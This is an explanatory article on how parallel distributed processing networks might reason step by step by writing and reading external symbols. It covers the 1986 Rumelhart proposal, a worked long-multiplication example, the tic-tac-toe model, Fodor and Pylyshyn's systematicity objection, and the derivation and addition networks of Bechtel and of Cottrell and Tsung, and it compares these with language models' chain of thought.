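# Pattern-completing networks that reason step by step with written symbols

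## What is a pattern-completing network, and why is step-by-step reasoning hard for it?

Parallel distributed processing (PDP) was a research programme of the 1980s that modelled thought as activity spreading through networks of simple units. In *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, a chapter of the programme's two-volume founding text (1986), Rumelhart, Smolensky and two colleagues asked how people manage logic and mathematics if the brain only completes patterns. They suggested that people write symbols down, look at them, and write the next ones. The proposal is topical again because language models, the AI systems that produce text, also tend to solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps and using them as input.

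### Units, weights and settling

A unit is a simple processing element, loosely modelled on a nerve cell. At any moment it has an activation, which in the networks below is a number between 0 (off) and 1 (on). Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. An active unit pushes its neighbour towards on if the weight is positive and towards off if it is negative. A unit's net input is the sum of its neighbours' activations, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, plus any input from outside the network. Hinton (1989) called models of this general kind "connectionist", and the term is still used.

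Pattern completion means filling in the missing parts of a pattern from the parts given. *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, by McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, describes a model of reading that does this. The model is a network with units for letters in each position of a four-letter word and units for whole words. If the display shows W, O and R clearly, followed by a smudged letter that could be R or K, the units for R and K in the last position at first become equally active. Of the words the network has units for, only WORK fits all four positions, so the WORK unit grows stronger than its rivals and sends activation back to K, which then suppresses R. The network can also complete strings it has no word unit for. Given YEAD with the second letter half hidden, so that it could be E or F, it fills in E because the units for similar words, such as YEAR, BEAD and HEAD, all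 become slightly active and strengthen E. The network contains no spelling rule, though a person watching its output might well write one down.

This back-and-forth, in which units adjust to one another until their activity is stable, is settling (the 1986 authors also say "relaxation"). It looks as though it could go on forever, or end anywhere. The physicist John Hopfield showed in 1982 that for one class of networks it cannot. If the weight from A to B equals the weight from B to A, and the units update one at a time, then the network always moves towards states that better satisfy the constraints in its weights. Rumelhart and colleagues call the measure of this satisfaction goodness:

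G = Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ aⱼ + Σ inputᵢ aᵢ

The first sum multiplies the weight between each pair of units by both units' activations, counting each pair once. The second multiplies each unit's outside input by its activation. When both units in a pair are on, a positive weight between them adds to goodness and a negative weight subtracts from it. If either unit is off, the weight contributes nothing.

Three units are enough to see it work. Let them stand for the presence of an oven, a sink and a bathtub in a room, with weights of +1 between oven and sink, −2 between oven and bathtub, and +1 between sink and bathtub. Somebody reports an oven, so the oven unit stays on throughout. There is no other outside input, and four states remain possible:

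| Sink | Bathtub | Goodness |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 |
| on | off | +1 |
| off | on | −2 |
| on | on | +1 − 2 + 1 = 0 |

The best state is oven and sink, with a goodness of 1. The network can reach this state without using the table. If only the oven is on at first, the sink unit has a net input of +1, so it comes on. The bathtub unit then receives −2 from the oven and +1 from the sink, for a net input of −1, so it stays off, and no unit changes after that. Each unit responds only to its own net input. If the input is a bathtub instead of an oven, the same three weights produce bathtub and sink, with the oven off. The weights store the knowledge about rooms, and the input determines which pattern the network completes.

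The larger case in the 1986 chapter has 40 units, each representing a descriptor such as "ceiling", "sofa", "toaster" or "very small". Two people imagined offices, living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and bedrooms and said which descriptors applied, producing 80 room descriptions. The weights were then calculated from how often descriptors occurred together. The weight between two units was large and positive if their descriptors tended to be present together and absent together, large and negative if they tended to exclude each other, and zero if they were statistically independent. Each unit also received a small constant input, or bias, reflecting how common its descriptor was.

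With 40 on-off units, the network has 2⁴⁰ possible states, about a trillion. But when the researchers switched on "ceiling" and one other descriptor and let the network settle, it always ended in one of five states, which correspond to the five kinds of room. Switching on "oven" led it to add a sink, a refrigerator, a toaster, a coffeepot, a small size and other features of an ordinary kitchen. With "bed" and "sofa" both on, it settled on a large bedroom with an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace, which matches none of the five prototypes. This flexibility was the chapter's main point about such networks. The kitchen pattern forms in response to the input, and no unit or file in memory holds the concept "kitchen". The researchers say they did not design the demonstration as a formal experiment, and they adjusted the data a little to bring out certain points, so it is only slight evidence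 about people, but it shows what the mechanism can do.

Settling does not guarantee the best answer, because the network stops at the first peak in goodness it reaches. The chapter illustrates this with a 16-unit network for the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that a viewer can see as facing either of two ways. Most runs ended in one of the two proper readings, but with strong outside input the network sometimes settled on an impossible cube with two front faces. That state had lower goodness than the proper readings, but changing any single unit would not have raised it.

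### The rival view: rules applied to symbols

When the PDP group was writing, the established account of thought was quite different. Newell and Simon (1975) gave its best-known statement in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. In their account, a symbol is a physical pattern that can be part of a larger structure called an expression, roughly as a word can be part of a sentence. A physical symbol system contains expressions and processes that create, copy, modify and destroy them. They hypothesised that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". This means that anything generally intelligent, including a person, would turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and that any such system of sufficient size could be organised to be intelligent.

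Rogers and McClelland (2014), in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, illustrate the view with the English past tense. The rule retrieves the sounds of a verb, adds the past-tense ending, and adjusts the pronunciation to suit the verb's last sound. It works as well on a newly coined verb as on "walk", because it requires only that the item be a verb.

Logic seems to suit this theory well. From "if P then Q" and "P" one can infer "Q", whatever P and Q are about. Newell and Simon trace their hypothesis to the formal logic of Frege, Whitehead and Russell, who had made proof a matter of manipulating meaningless tokens according to rules about their shape and arrangement. A settling network has no obvious counterpart to such rules. The room network completes a kitchen because of what ovens and sinks are like, so it couldn't draw inferences about arbitrary P's and Q's. Philosophers later developed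 this gap into a general objection to PDP, known as the systematicity objection.

Long multiplication seems to favour rules for much the same reason. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a child who has learned the times table and the procedure can multiply any of them, including pairs they have never seen. Rules also seem to suit multiplication because its steps have an order, with the carry from one column needed before the next column can use it. The procedure also treats the same digit differently in different places, so the two 3s in 343 stand for three hundred and for three. A symbol system handles this easily because it can contain several copies of one symbol in different positions. The room network has a single unit for "easy-chair", so it cannot represent a room with two of them. The paper describing the network acknowledges this problem and says that one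 would have to imagine several sets of units, one for each role a chair might play.

Researchers wanted an alternative to rules partly because rules did badly at the things networks did well. Rogers and McClelland compare "The birdwatcher saw the bird with binoculars" with "The bird saw the birdwatcher with binoculars". The grammar is the same in both, but readers give the binoculars to the birdwatcher each time, using what they know about birds. The past-tense rule also has exceptions, many of which partly follow it ("kept", "said", "left"). Another reason was speed. McClelland and colleagues point out that recognising even one word would take a vast number of small operations if they were performed one after another, and nerve cells are too slow for that. People also tend to get faster when they have more clues, whereas extra clues give a serial program more to check.

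Neither side explained everything. The networks explained perception and memory well but seemed to explain proof and calculation poorly.

### Why a settled network stops

Step-by-step reasoning is hard for these networks because they settle into a stable state and then stop changing. A network is stable when every unit's net input pushes it towards the activation it already has. In the oven example, the sink unit receives +1 and is on, and the bathtub unit receives −1 and is off, so updating them again changes nothing. The weights stay fixed while the network works on a problem, so it gives only one answer unless the input changes. Rumelhart and colleagues present this as a common criticism of their models and agree that, taken at face value, it yields an absurd picture of the mind, in which a person in an unchanging room would have one thought and keep it.

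Step-by-step reasoning is also hard because a set of units can hold only one pattern at a time. The network has to keep an intermediate result while it works out the next one. If it uses the same units for both, the new pattern overwrites the old one.

The chapter's reply begins with timing. It assumes that the network settles in a few tenths of a second and then stays in much the same state for about half a second, though these figures were not measured. An event shorter than that, such as recognising a face, would be a single act of settling, with all the units working in parallel. Thinking that lasts several seconds would be a series of settled states, and the chapter suggests that the contents of consciousness are such a series. McClelland and colleagues also describe thought as moving from state to state two or three times a second, but they were part of the same group and writing in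 the same book, so their agreement adds little support.

On this picture, the network works serially because each new input from outside starts a new round of settling. The timing doesn't explain where the next input comes from. Somebody watching a film gets new input continually and without effort, but a multiplication problem on a sheet of paper stays the same until somebody writes on the sheet. The 1986 account of logic starts from that observation.

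### Language models, and how they differ

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next item. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To produce text, software picks an item according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

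The items are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words are single tokens, but other languages often need more than one token per word. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has twelve words and takes 27 tokens.

A forward pass is one run of a language model from its input text to its prediction of the next token. The model's units are arranged in layers. Activity moves through the layers in order, and the last layer outputs probabilities for the next token. As in the older networks, the knowledge is in the weights, which training sets and which stay fixed during the pass. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

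Chain of thought is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer, such as the separate lines of a calculation. An early form was called a scratchpad.

Takeoff is the period in which AI systems speed up their own improvement, and an intelligence explosion is a very fast takeoff. How fast a takeoff could be depends partly on whether improving such a system's reasoning requires a better network or better symbols and tools for the network to work with.

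Predicting the next token is a fairly direct form of pattern completion. The text so far is the given part of the pattern, the next token is the missing part, and the network fills it in using regularities stored in its weights during training. After "The square root of 4 is", a well-trained model puts most of its probability on "2", much as the reading network put its activation on K.

The mechanism is different, though. In a settling network, influence runs both ways along every connection, so the WORK unit can change how a letter is identified, and the network keeps updating until it is stable. In a forward pass, activity moves once through a fixed number of layers, which is the same for easy and hard tokens. Later layers cannot revise earlier ones within the pass, and the pass ends whether or not the result is stable. A language model also has no resting state of the kind that stopped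 the room network, because every token it writes becomes part of its next input.

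## How did the 1986 proposal get logic out of pattern completion?

A settled network stays in the same state until its input changes, but its own output can change that input. Rumelhart and colleagues use playing a game as the standard example. The player's network takes the board position as input and settles into a state in which some of the units stand for a move. The player makes the move and the opponent replies. This changes the board, so the network has a new input and settles again. The sequence of moves comes from this feedback loop between the network and the board.

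This keeps the network going but doesn't yet make it reason. The 1986 proposal calls such a system "entirely reactive" because it only responds to whatever position it meets. To explain logic and mathematics, the proposal adds a claim about what people put into their surroundings.

### Three abilities

The 1986 proposal suggests that people solve logical and mathematical problems by turning them into the kinds of problems they are already good at, and that three abilities make this possible.

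People are good at matching patterns, which here means settling quickly on an interpretation of what is in front of them. Perceiving, remembering and understanding all depend on this ability, which other animals probably share. People are also good at predicting what will follow from an action or event, which the authors think is probably crucial to the survival of any organism that depends on learning. Finally, people are good at manipulating their environment, and in particular at changing it so that part of it represents something. They can move a stone off a path, but they can also put a stone in a bag for each sheep that passes, so that the stones represent the sheep. The authors think this last skill sets human intellectual achievements apart from those of other animals.

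The point of the proposal is that logic has to come from using the three abilities together, because none of them is itself an ability to do logic.

Pattern matching alone can solve many problems. Rumelhart and colleagues say that a chess expert can look at a board and "see" the right move, and they assume that this works just like perceiving anything else. In their view, people become experts largely by learning to see answers that beginners have to work out. But few people, if any, can look at 343 times 822 and see the answer. This problem needs a serial process, which people can carry out because they can manipulate their environment.

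### Working out 343 times 822

The chapter prints only the start of the calculation. Somebody who has learned the school method writes 822 under 343, looks at the two numbers, and sees that a 6 belongs underneath, on the right. Once the 6 is on the page, they look again and see what to write next. The rest of the calculation follows in the same way, and the finished page looks like this:

```
      343
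      822
   ------
      686
     686
   2744
   ------
   281946
```

The table below follows the whole calculation. "Carry" means a small digit that the person writes above the next column as a reminder.

| Step | Seen on the page | Recalled | Written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right-hand 2 of 822, right-hand 3 of 343 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 6 |
| 2 | the same 2, and the 4 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 8, to the left of the 6 |
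| 3 | the same 2, and the left-hand 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 6, completing 686 |
| 4–6 | middle 2 of 822, with 3, 4 and 3 in turn | the same three products | 686 again, one place further left |
| 7 | the 8, and the right-hand 3 | 8 × 3 = 24 | 4, two places from the right; carry 2 |
| 8 | the 8, the 4 and the carried 2 | 8 × 4 = 32; 32 + 2 = 34 | 4; carry 3 |
| 9 | the 8, the left-hand 3 and the carried 3 | 8 × 3 = 24; 24 + 3 = 27 | 27, completing 2744 |
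| 10 | right-hand column: 6 | nothing to add | 6 |
| 11 | next column: 8, 6 | 8 + 6 = 14 | 4; carry 1 |
| 12 | next column: 6, 8, 4 and the carried 1 | 6 + 8 + 4 + 1 = 19 | 9; carry 1 |
| 13 | next column: 6, 4 and the carried 1 | 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 | 1; carry 1 |
| 14 | next column: 7 and the carried 1 | 7 + 1 = 8 | 8 |
| 15 | last column: 2 | nothing to add | 2, completing 281946 |

The digits are external symbols, meaning marks that a system produces and then takes as input. The digits and the conventions for lining them up, shifting them and carrying form a notation. The person repeats a write-and-read loop of reading the symbols so far, completing the pattern and writing the next symbol.

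The "recalled" column contains only multiplication facts and small sums that a schoolchild could know by heart, and no number in it is larger than 34. This helps explain how a network could do long multiplication, which was a puzzle because children can multiply numbers they have never seen together. Each multiplication step in the written method uses two single digits, and there are only 100 ordered pairs of those. A network that knows their products, can do small additions and can find its place on the page can multiply 343 by 822 without having seen the two numbers together before.

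Most of what the person would otherwise have to remember is written on the page. When the adding begins at step 10, the page holds ten digits of intermediate results, and the person can have forgotten all of them. The page also shows how far they have got. If the first row contains two digits, the next digit to multiply must be the left-hand 3. The position of each row shows its size. The last row stands for 343 times 800, which is 274,400, but the person doesn't have to think about hundreds while writing it, because they start two places to the left.

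People do some of the work in their heads. At step 12 there are four numbers to add, and most people would keep the running totals, 14 and then 18, in memory. They also have to know that they are multiplying, because the layout in the chapter has no multiplication sign. Somebody who wanted to add the two numbers would look at the same page and write 5 where the table has 6.

Rumelhart and colleagues call this "real symbol processing" and say they are beginning to think it is the main kind people can do. Their account differs sharply from that of Newell and Simon, who required an intelligent system to contain both the symbols and the processes that change them. In the 1986 account, the symbols can be on a sheet of paper, while the head contains a network that has learned what to write in response to them. Rumelhart and colleagues conclude that the environment becomes an extension of the mind.

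Another advantage of symbols on paper is that a person can look at them again and see something other than what they meant when they wrote them. In the example, somebody about to start the second row might notice that the next digit of 822 is another 2 and copy out 686 instead of multiplying again, even though they didn't write the first row for that purpose. The authors think this freedom lets people reach solutions without seeing the whole way there in advance, and helps them find new features in a notation and extend it.

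### Doing it in the head

People can also do sums and solve logical puzzles without writing anything down, which seems to count against the proposal. The authors call this the tricky part of their story, and "the part that fools us".

The authors suppose that the system has two sets of units. One is the network described so far, which takes in a scene and settles on an action. The other takes in the intended action and settles on a prediction of how the scene will change. They expect this second network to run all the time, because people constantly form expectations about the results of what they do. If the person doesn't carry out the action, the prediction can take the place of the missing input from the world. The first network takes in the predicted scene and settles on another action, the second predicts the result, and the loop continues without outside input. The authors call this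 mental simulation and suggest that it may also explain why people get better at complicated movements by practising them in imagination.

Writing is an action, so the same arrangement applies to it. Somebody who has done a lot of arithmetic on paper has learned what the page looks like after each stroke. They can therefore imagine the 6 under 343 and 822, look at the imagined page, and see what comes next. This is the original claim about internalisation, which means learning to do without external symbols. In the 1986 account, a system does this by imagining the symbols, although it could also compute the steps inside the network without any symbols, real or imagined.

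The 1986 proposal's example from logic is a syllogism, an argument that draws a conclusion from two general statements. Suppose that all A are B, and that no C are B. A person can draw a circle for A, a larger circle around it for B, and a circle for C that lies entirely outside B. The circles for A and C don't touch, so no A is C. The person reaches this conclusion by drawing what the two statements describe and looking at the result, without consulting a rule of inference. According to the proposal, with some practice they can imagine the circles instead.

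Rumelhart and colleagues use this to answer the objection that people don't need diagrams because they can solve syllogisms mentally. They think the mental ability derives from the physical one, so it doesn't show that external symbols are unimportant. The reply is reasonable, since on their account people with enough practice should be able to work without paper. But it also makes the account harder to test, because success with or without paper fits it. Better evidence against it would be someone who could do long multiplication mentally without ever having learned a written, drawn or spoken method. Rumelhart and colleagues report no experiment on any of this.

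The 1986 proposal limits this claim to problems that are simple enough. To multiply 343 by 822 mentally, a person would have to hold ten digits of intermediate results in place on an imagined page while adding them up, and few people can do that. If mental arithmetic is imagined writing, it should get harder as the imagined page fills up, even when each step stays easy.

Language fits the account too, though less neatly. A network could take in a sentence and settle on an interpretation together with a reply. Two people with such networks could hold a conversation, and perhaps a logical argument. One person with a good enough model of somebody else could hold the argument alone. The last step is to drop the model of the other person and let a single network both produce sentences and react to them. The authors connect this with the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's work on inner speech.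 They think that repeating one's own words is one way of moving from one state to the next, but not that all thinking is inner speech.

The words then affect the thought. A sentence expresses only some parts of the interpretation that led to it, which may have been much richer. When the sentence comes back as input, the next state depends heavily on those parts. The 1986 proposal calls this role for language "almost Whorfian", after the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who argued that the language people speak shapes how they think.

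They admit that the line between external and internal is hard to draw here. Saying something aloud creates a symbol the speaker can hear, much as writing creates one the writer can see, and people solving a hard problem in a noisy place sometimes talk themselves through it. They believe that instructing oneself silently works in essentially the same way as following someone else's instruction.

### The tic-tac-toe model

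The authors built one working model to illustrate these ideas, and it plays tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses). It has 67 units. Eighteen represent the board, with nine for the squares where the player has a piece and nine for the squares where the opponent has one. Another nine represent the possible moves. The remaining 40 are detectors, which the researchers designed by hand. There are eight ways of getting three in a row, and each of these lines has five detectors:

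| Detector | What turns it on | Support for moves in that line |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly doublet | two of the player's own pieces, with the third square free | strongest, because the move wins |
| Opponent doublet | two of the opponent's pieces, with the third square free | very strong, because the move blocks a win |
| Friendly singleton | one of the player's pieces in an otherwise open line | weaker |
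| Opponent singleton | one of the opponent's pieces in an otherwise open line | weaker |
| Empty line | no pieces | weak |

The move units suppress one another, so usually only the one with the most support stays on. A piece on a square strongly suppresses the unit for moving there, which keeps the network from choosing an occupied square. On an empty board, only the empty-line detectors are active. The centre square lies on four lines, a corner on three and the middle of a side on two, so the network usually opens in the centre.

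In one run, the player has a piece in the centre and the opponent has the two top corners. As the network settles, the detectors respond to the empty bottom row, the player's single piece in the middle row, the opponent's single piece in the left column and the opponent's pair along the top. The unit for the top middle square gains strength and wins out over the others, so the network blocks the opponent's row. The move also gives the player two in a row down the middle column, although the network hasn't planned that far ahead.

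The model is an ordinary settling network whose units update in random order, so when two moves have nearly equal support, it sometimes settles on the weaker one. This doesn't happen when a move would win the game or block the opponent from winning.

To simulate a game internally, the model needs a way to predict the opponent's replies. Rumelhart and colleagues used a second copy of the same network and swapped its board units, so that it treated the opponent's pieces as its own. The two copies took turns, each settling on a move in response to the other's. In the published game, the imagined opponent answers the opening badly, and the player exploits the mistake and wins.

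The model shows that networks that only settle can produce a sensible sequence of actions without a separate controller to trigger each step. The sequence can also continue when one network's predictions replace the real opponent. Both results are relevant to the criticism that such networks get stuck.

The game-playing model shows much less about reasoning with symbols, because it uses no notation. The pieces on the board are the game itself and don't represent another problem in the way the digits 343 represent a quantity. The model therefore doesn't use the ability that was supposed to explain logic and mathematics. It also doesn't learn. The researchers chose the detectors and gave the network its model of the opponent, whereas people are supposed to build their models of the world from experience. A copy of the player is also an unusually convenient opponent to predict, and the researchers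 acknowledge that a model of the opponent could in general be quite different from the player.

The model doesn't use mental simulation to choose its moves. The authors say that such simulation would let people judge the consequences of an action before taking it. The two networks play an imagined game to the end, but the description includes no way to change the first move if the game turns out badly. Networks that learned to work with written symbols came later.

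### What the authors left open

Rumelhart and colleagues call their ideas about thinking "highly speculative" and say that these ideas don't depend on any particular PDP model. In a footnote near the start of the chapter, they add that all four of them agree with its general flavour, but not all endorse the exact details.

Goals are the largest gap in the mechanism. The authors accept that people don't always respond to the same sight in the same way, and that goals hold long sequences of thought together. They suggest that a goal could be another pattern of activation, feeding into the network alongside what the person sees. This would explain how somebody looking at 343 above 822 knows whether to multiply and write a 6 or add and write a 5. But long multiplication also has goals inside goals, since the person has to finish a row, start the next one in the right place and remember to add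 the rows at the end. The authors say it isn't hard to imagine a network learning to set such subgoals, but they don't describe one that does.

Although they oppose Newell and Simon, they think that a production system, a program made up of if-then rules such as "if the digits are 2 and 3, write 6", can describe slow, serial thinking reasonably well. But they warn against assuming that the fast processes underneath follow the same sort of rules. Production systems can in principle carry out any computation, so it is easy to write one that fits almost anything people do. The rule about 2 and 3 may describe the network's behavior in step 1 perfectly well even if the network contains no such rule.

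The account's hardest problem is explaining where notations come from. It explains how somebody can use long multiplication, but not how anyone could have invented it. Inventing a notation seems to require insight into the problem it is meant to solve, and the authors say this may be the highest intellectual ability people have. They also concede that it may involve a kind of abstract thinking outside their "simple-minded view". If some people can think abstractly without a notation, then pattern completion with external symbols does not explain all of human reasoning, and may leave out the most impressive part.

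Their partial answer is that people rarely have to invent a notation from nothing. Most notations come from the surrounding culture, where they developed over long periods from simpler ones, and a new one is usually a modified old one. Schools then teach them. A notation retains the insight that went into it, so a child who starts the last row two places to the left benefits from place value without having to discover it. On this account, notations are invented more gradually, but somebody still has to see that each modification would help, and the authors have no model of how that happens.

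A network could also keep going without writing on paper, by feeding its own activity back to itself. *The Architecture of Mind*, Rumelhart's 1989 survey of connectionism, describes networks that produce sequences this way. One of them, by Michael Jordan, has "plan" units that specify which sequence to produce and "context" units that receive the network's previous outputs and so track its place in the sequence. Researchers had used variations of this design to produce speech sounds, movements and the notes of a melody. A related network by Jeffrey Elman takes in a sequence one element at a time and learns to recognise it or to predict the next element. Unlike the tic-tac-toe player, these networks learned their weights from examples. They stored earlier steps as a pattern of activity in their context units rather than as written symbols.

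## Did networks built this way learn to reason?

In the decade after the 1986 proposal, researchers trained networks to write logical derivations line by line and to add numbers column by column. The networks learned both tasks and got most steps right on problems they had not seen in training. But the problems were small, and the logic network had a kind of help that a person with pencil and paper doesn't get. The logic experiments were partly an answer to two critics who argued that no such network could explain reasoning.

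### The systematicity objection

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), start from the fact that anyone who can think one thought can also think its rearrangements. For example, anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They call this property systematicity.

A phrase book shows what an unsystematic ability would be like. A traveller can memorise the foreign words for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each phrase is a separate item. Nobody knows their native language in this way. The argument against networks then goes roughly as follows:

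1. Whoever can think a thought can also think its rearrangements.
2. To think a thought is to be in a mental state that represents something. (PDP researchers accept this.)
3. The only good explanation of systematicity is that the two mental representations consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
4. Representations in a connectionist network don't have parts arranged in this way. A unit labelled "John loves the girl" is a single item, and its label has no effect on what the network does.
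5. So the mind, at the level of thoughts, is not a connectionist network.

Fodor and Pylyshyn apply the same reasoning to inference. A network might have a unit for "P and Q and R" that switches on the unit for P, but no connection from the unit for "P and Q" to the unit for P. Someone whose mind worked this way could conclude that John went to the store on hearing that John, Mary and Susan went, but not on hearing that John and Mary went. People don't have gaps like that. A connectionist could add the missing connection, and do so in every such case. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this only stipulates the result, and that a theory of the mind has to explain why nature produces only systematic minds.

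The only option they leave their opponents is that the brain might be a network that runs a symbol system, much as a computer's circuits run a program. But then the symbol system would explain the thinking, and the network would explain only matters such as speed and resistance to damage. This became known as "mere implementation".

A separate argument concerns memory. A Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, uses fixed rules to read and write symbols on a tape. Adding tape gives it more memory without changing those rules. Adding memory to a network means adding units, which changes the network. Fodor and Pylyshyn mention in passing that people often cope better with difficult sentences if they have pencil and paper. They treat this as a point about limited resources, but paper also adds memory to a network without changing its connections.

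### Putting the syntax on the page

Bechtel's *Natural Deduction in Connectionist Systems* (1994) builds a reply on that possibility. Bechtel grants that syntax explains systematicity, but places the syntax in external symbols. In Turing machine terms, a person's head may need to contain only the device that reads and writes symbols, while the tape is a sheet of paper or a spoken sentence. The symbols on the tape have parts and an order. The network has to respond to them correctly and write further symbols that fit, but its internal activity need not have the same structure.

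This denies premise 3. "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" do have the same parts, but those parts are words in a public language. A network that has learned to put the lover first and the loved one last can write either sentence, depending on who loves whom. Long multiplication works the same way, since its notation allows digits in any order.

The reply doesn't answer the whole objection. Fodor and Pylyshyn think animals are systematic too. They expect that an animal that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. If they are right, notation can't explain the animal's systematicity, because the animal has no notation. Bechtel also counts inner speech as external to the processing system. This lets his account include silent reasoning, but silently rehearsed words are structured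 symbols in the head, which is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn argued for.

The reply is most convincing for reasoning that people learn to do with written symbols, such as formal logic. Bechtel came to it partly from teaching logic. Students often couldn't tell a valid form of argument from a similar invalid one, even after a lecture on the difference, and needed long practice before they could do so reliably. This suggested that they were learning to recognise patterns, and that a network might learn to do the same.

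### A network that writes derivations

Bechtel began with short arguments. One valid form is "if p then q; p; therefore q". Swapping its second premise and its conclusion gives the invalid "if p then q; q; therefore p". Bechtel filled in twelve such forms, half of them valid, with the letters A to D and their negations to make 576 arguments. One network learned to name an argument's form and judge its validity. After training on 384 arguments, it was right about 161 of 192 new ones. Another network had to fill in whatever part Bechtel had left blank. It correctly supplied the missing premise or conclusion in 125 of 128 new cases, but made errors in 34 of 64 when the form and validity were missing.

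Judging an argument takes only one step. A derivation takes several, and whoever writes it has to choose steps that lead to the conclusion from among the many that would be valid. Suppose that the premises are "A or B", "if B then C" and "not A", and the task is to derive "C or D":

| Pass | What the network has as input | What it should write | Why this follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the three premises and the goal, "C or D" | B | A or B, and not A |
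| 2 | the same, plus B | C | if B then C, and B |
| 3 | the same, plus B and C | C or D | C alone makes "C or D" true |

Bechtel's network went through a derivation in this way, with one pass for each new line. Activity moved once from 104 input units through a middle layer of 20 hidden units to 13 output units, so it was not a settling network. The input units formed eight groups of 13, and each group held one line, which could be the goal, a premise or a line already derived. Within a group, four units stood for the possible first letters and four for the possible second letters. Two more marked whether each letter was negated, and the last three stood for "and", "or" and "if-then". The output units used the same code for the next line. No record of earlier passes remained in the network, so each new line depended only on the current input, much as a person might work only from what is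 written on a page.

The problems followed 14 patterns of derivation, with three or four premises and three to five lines to derive. Bechtel put the first three premises in three orders and assigned the four letters in all 24 ways, which gives 1,008 derivations. Bechtel trained the network on 756 of them by backpropagation, a procedure that compares the output with the correct answer and adjusts each weight to reduce the difference. After 500 rounds, the network had mastered all 756. Bechtel then tested it on the remaining 252, which used the same patterns with letter assignments that were not in the training set.

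Those 252 derivations required 936 inferences, and the network got 767 right, or 81.9%. Bechtel also trained larger versions, with 40 hidden units, on problems in which some of the letters were negated:

| What was new in the test | Inferences correct |
|---|---|
| assignment of letters (20 hidden units) | 767 of 936 (81.9%) |
| placement of negations only (40 hidden units) | all |
| assignment of letters, with negations (40 hidden units) | 2,112 of 2,496 (84.6%) |
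| six new patterns of derivation (40 hidden units) | 198 of 252 (78.6%) |

The six new patterns are the most interesting test, because the network had to combine familiar kinds of inference in new sequences. It did almost as well on these as on familiar patterns. However, the new patterns were fairly close variations on the old ones, and the results were uneven. The network made 17 errors in 48 inferences on one pattern and 2 errors in 36 inferences on another.

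All 169 errors in the first test concerned letters. The network wrote a wrong letter, activated two at once, or activated none strongly enough to count. It never got a negation or a connective ("and", "or", "if-then") wrong, but this is weak evidence that it grasped logical form, because most of the difficulty was in choosing the letters. A connective appeared only in the last line of a derivation, and that line was always the goal, which the network had in its input from the start.

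In 80 of the 169 errors, the correct letter was still the most active. A simple addition to the network, in which the most active letter suppresses the others, would have raised the score to 90.5%.

The errors also came in clusters. The network made 76 of them in four closely similar patterns, and only 15 in four others that required the same number of inferences. In one group of 24 derivations whose first line should have been D, it got that line wrong 14 times, but it made no mistakes in the eight of these derivations that had their premises in one particular order. Bechtel takes such clusters as evidence that the network had learned patterns of inference, some of them incorrectly, because random slips would have been more scattered. That seems right, but the network could draw a conclusion from three premises in one order and not in another, which is the sort of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn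 said networks would allow.

An early version of the experiment used six patterns and a fixed order of premises. The logician John Nolt showed that three rules about the positions of statements would produce the right answers without any logic. Bechtel added the other orders and patterns to rule this out, and they do defeat Nolt's rules. It is hard to see how a simple trick could score 78.6% on new patterns. But the cluster of errors suggests that position still affected the network's answers.

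### Working from a perfect page

After each pass, Bechtel put the correct line into the input, even if the network had written a different one. So the network never worked from its own output, and the scores measure single steps from error-free input. In the 1986 proposal, by contrast, people read what they themselves have written.

The difference matters more as derivations get longer. If each step has the same chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance of getting every step right is the single-step chance multiplied by itself once for each further step:

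| Chance of getting one step right | 3 steps | 5 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78.6% (new patterns) | 49% | 30% | 3% |
| 81.9% (new letters) | 55% | 37% | 5% |
| 90.5% (new letters, strongest letter wins) | 74% | 61% | 22% |
| 99.3% | 98% | 97% | 90% |

Multiplying 343 by 822 with the written method took 15 steps. A network with Bechtel's main score would finish a calculation of that length correctly about one time in twenty. To do so nine times in ten, it would need to be right 99.3% of the time at each step.

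These figures are only a guide because the errors were not independent. The errors clustered in certain derivations, so more of the other derivations would have been entirely correct than the table implies. However, a wrong line stays on the page and can lead to further errors. If the network writes A in the first pass of the example above, the page contains both "A" and "not A", and nothing in its training resembled that. A person might notice the contradiction and cross out the line, but the network had no way to do so. Bechtel reports no test in which the network continued from its own lines, mistakes included, as language models do.

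### Adding without writing the carry

Cottrell and Tsung (1989), in *Learning Simple Arithmetic Procedures*, gave a network more control over its own work. They wanted to see what it would take to implement the 1986 proposal, and chose column addition as the task. They used base 4, which has the digits 0 to 3, so that the network would have only 16 pairs of digits to learn.

The network saw one column at a time and chose one of four actions at each step. It could write a digit, signal a carry, move on to the next column, or indicate that it was done. To add 13 and 12 in base 4, for instance, it should start with 3 and 2, which make 11, so it should write 1, signal a carry and move on. It should then see 1 and 1, write 3 because of the carry, move on again and stop, with 31 as the answer. Signalling a carry left no mark in the columns, so the network had to respond differently to the same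 two digits depending on whether the previous column had produced a carry.

Cottrell and Tsung compared Jordan's design, which feeds back a fading record of past outputs, with Elman's, which feeds back a copy of the activity of its 16 hidden units. Networks trained on 1% of the 4,096 possible sums of up to three digits learned those examples but did poorly on other sums. When training started with 8% of the sums, it got stuck. The researchers solved this by starting with 1% and doubling the set each time the network had more or less learned it. After training on 8% this way, the network could do nearly all the other sums.

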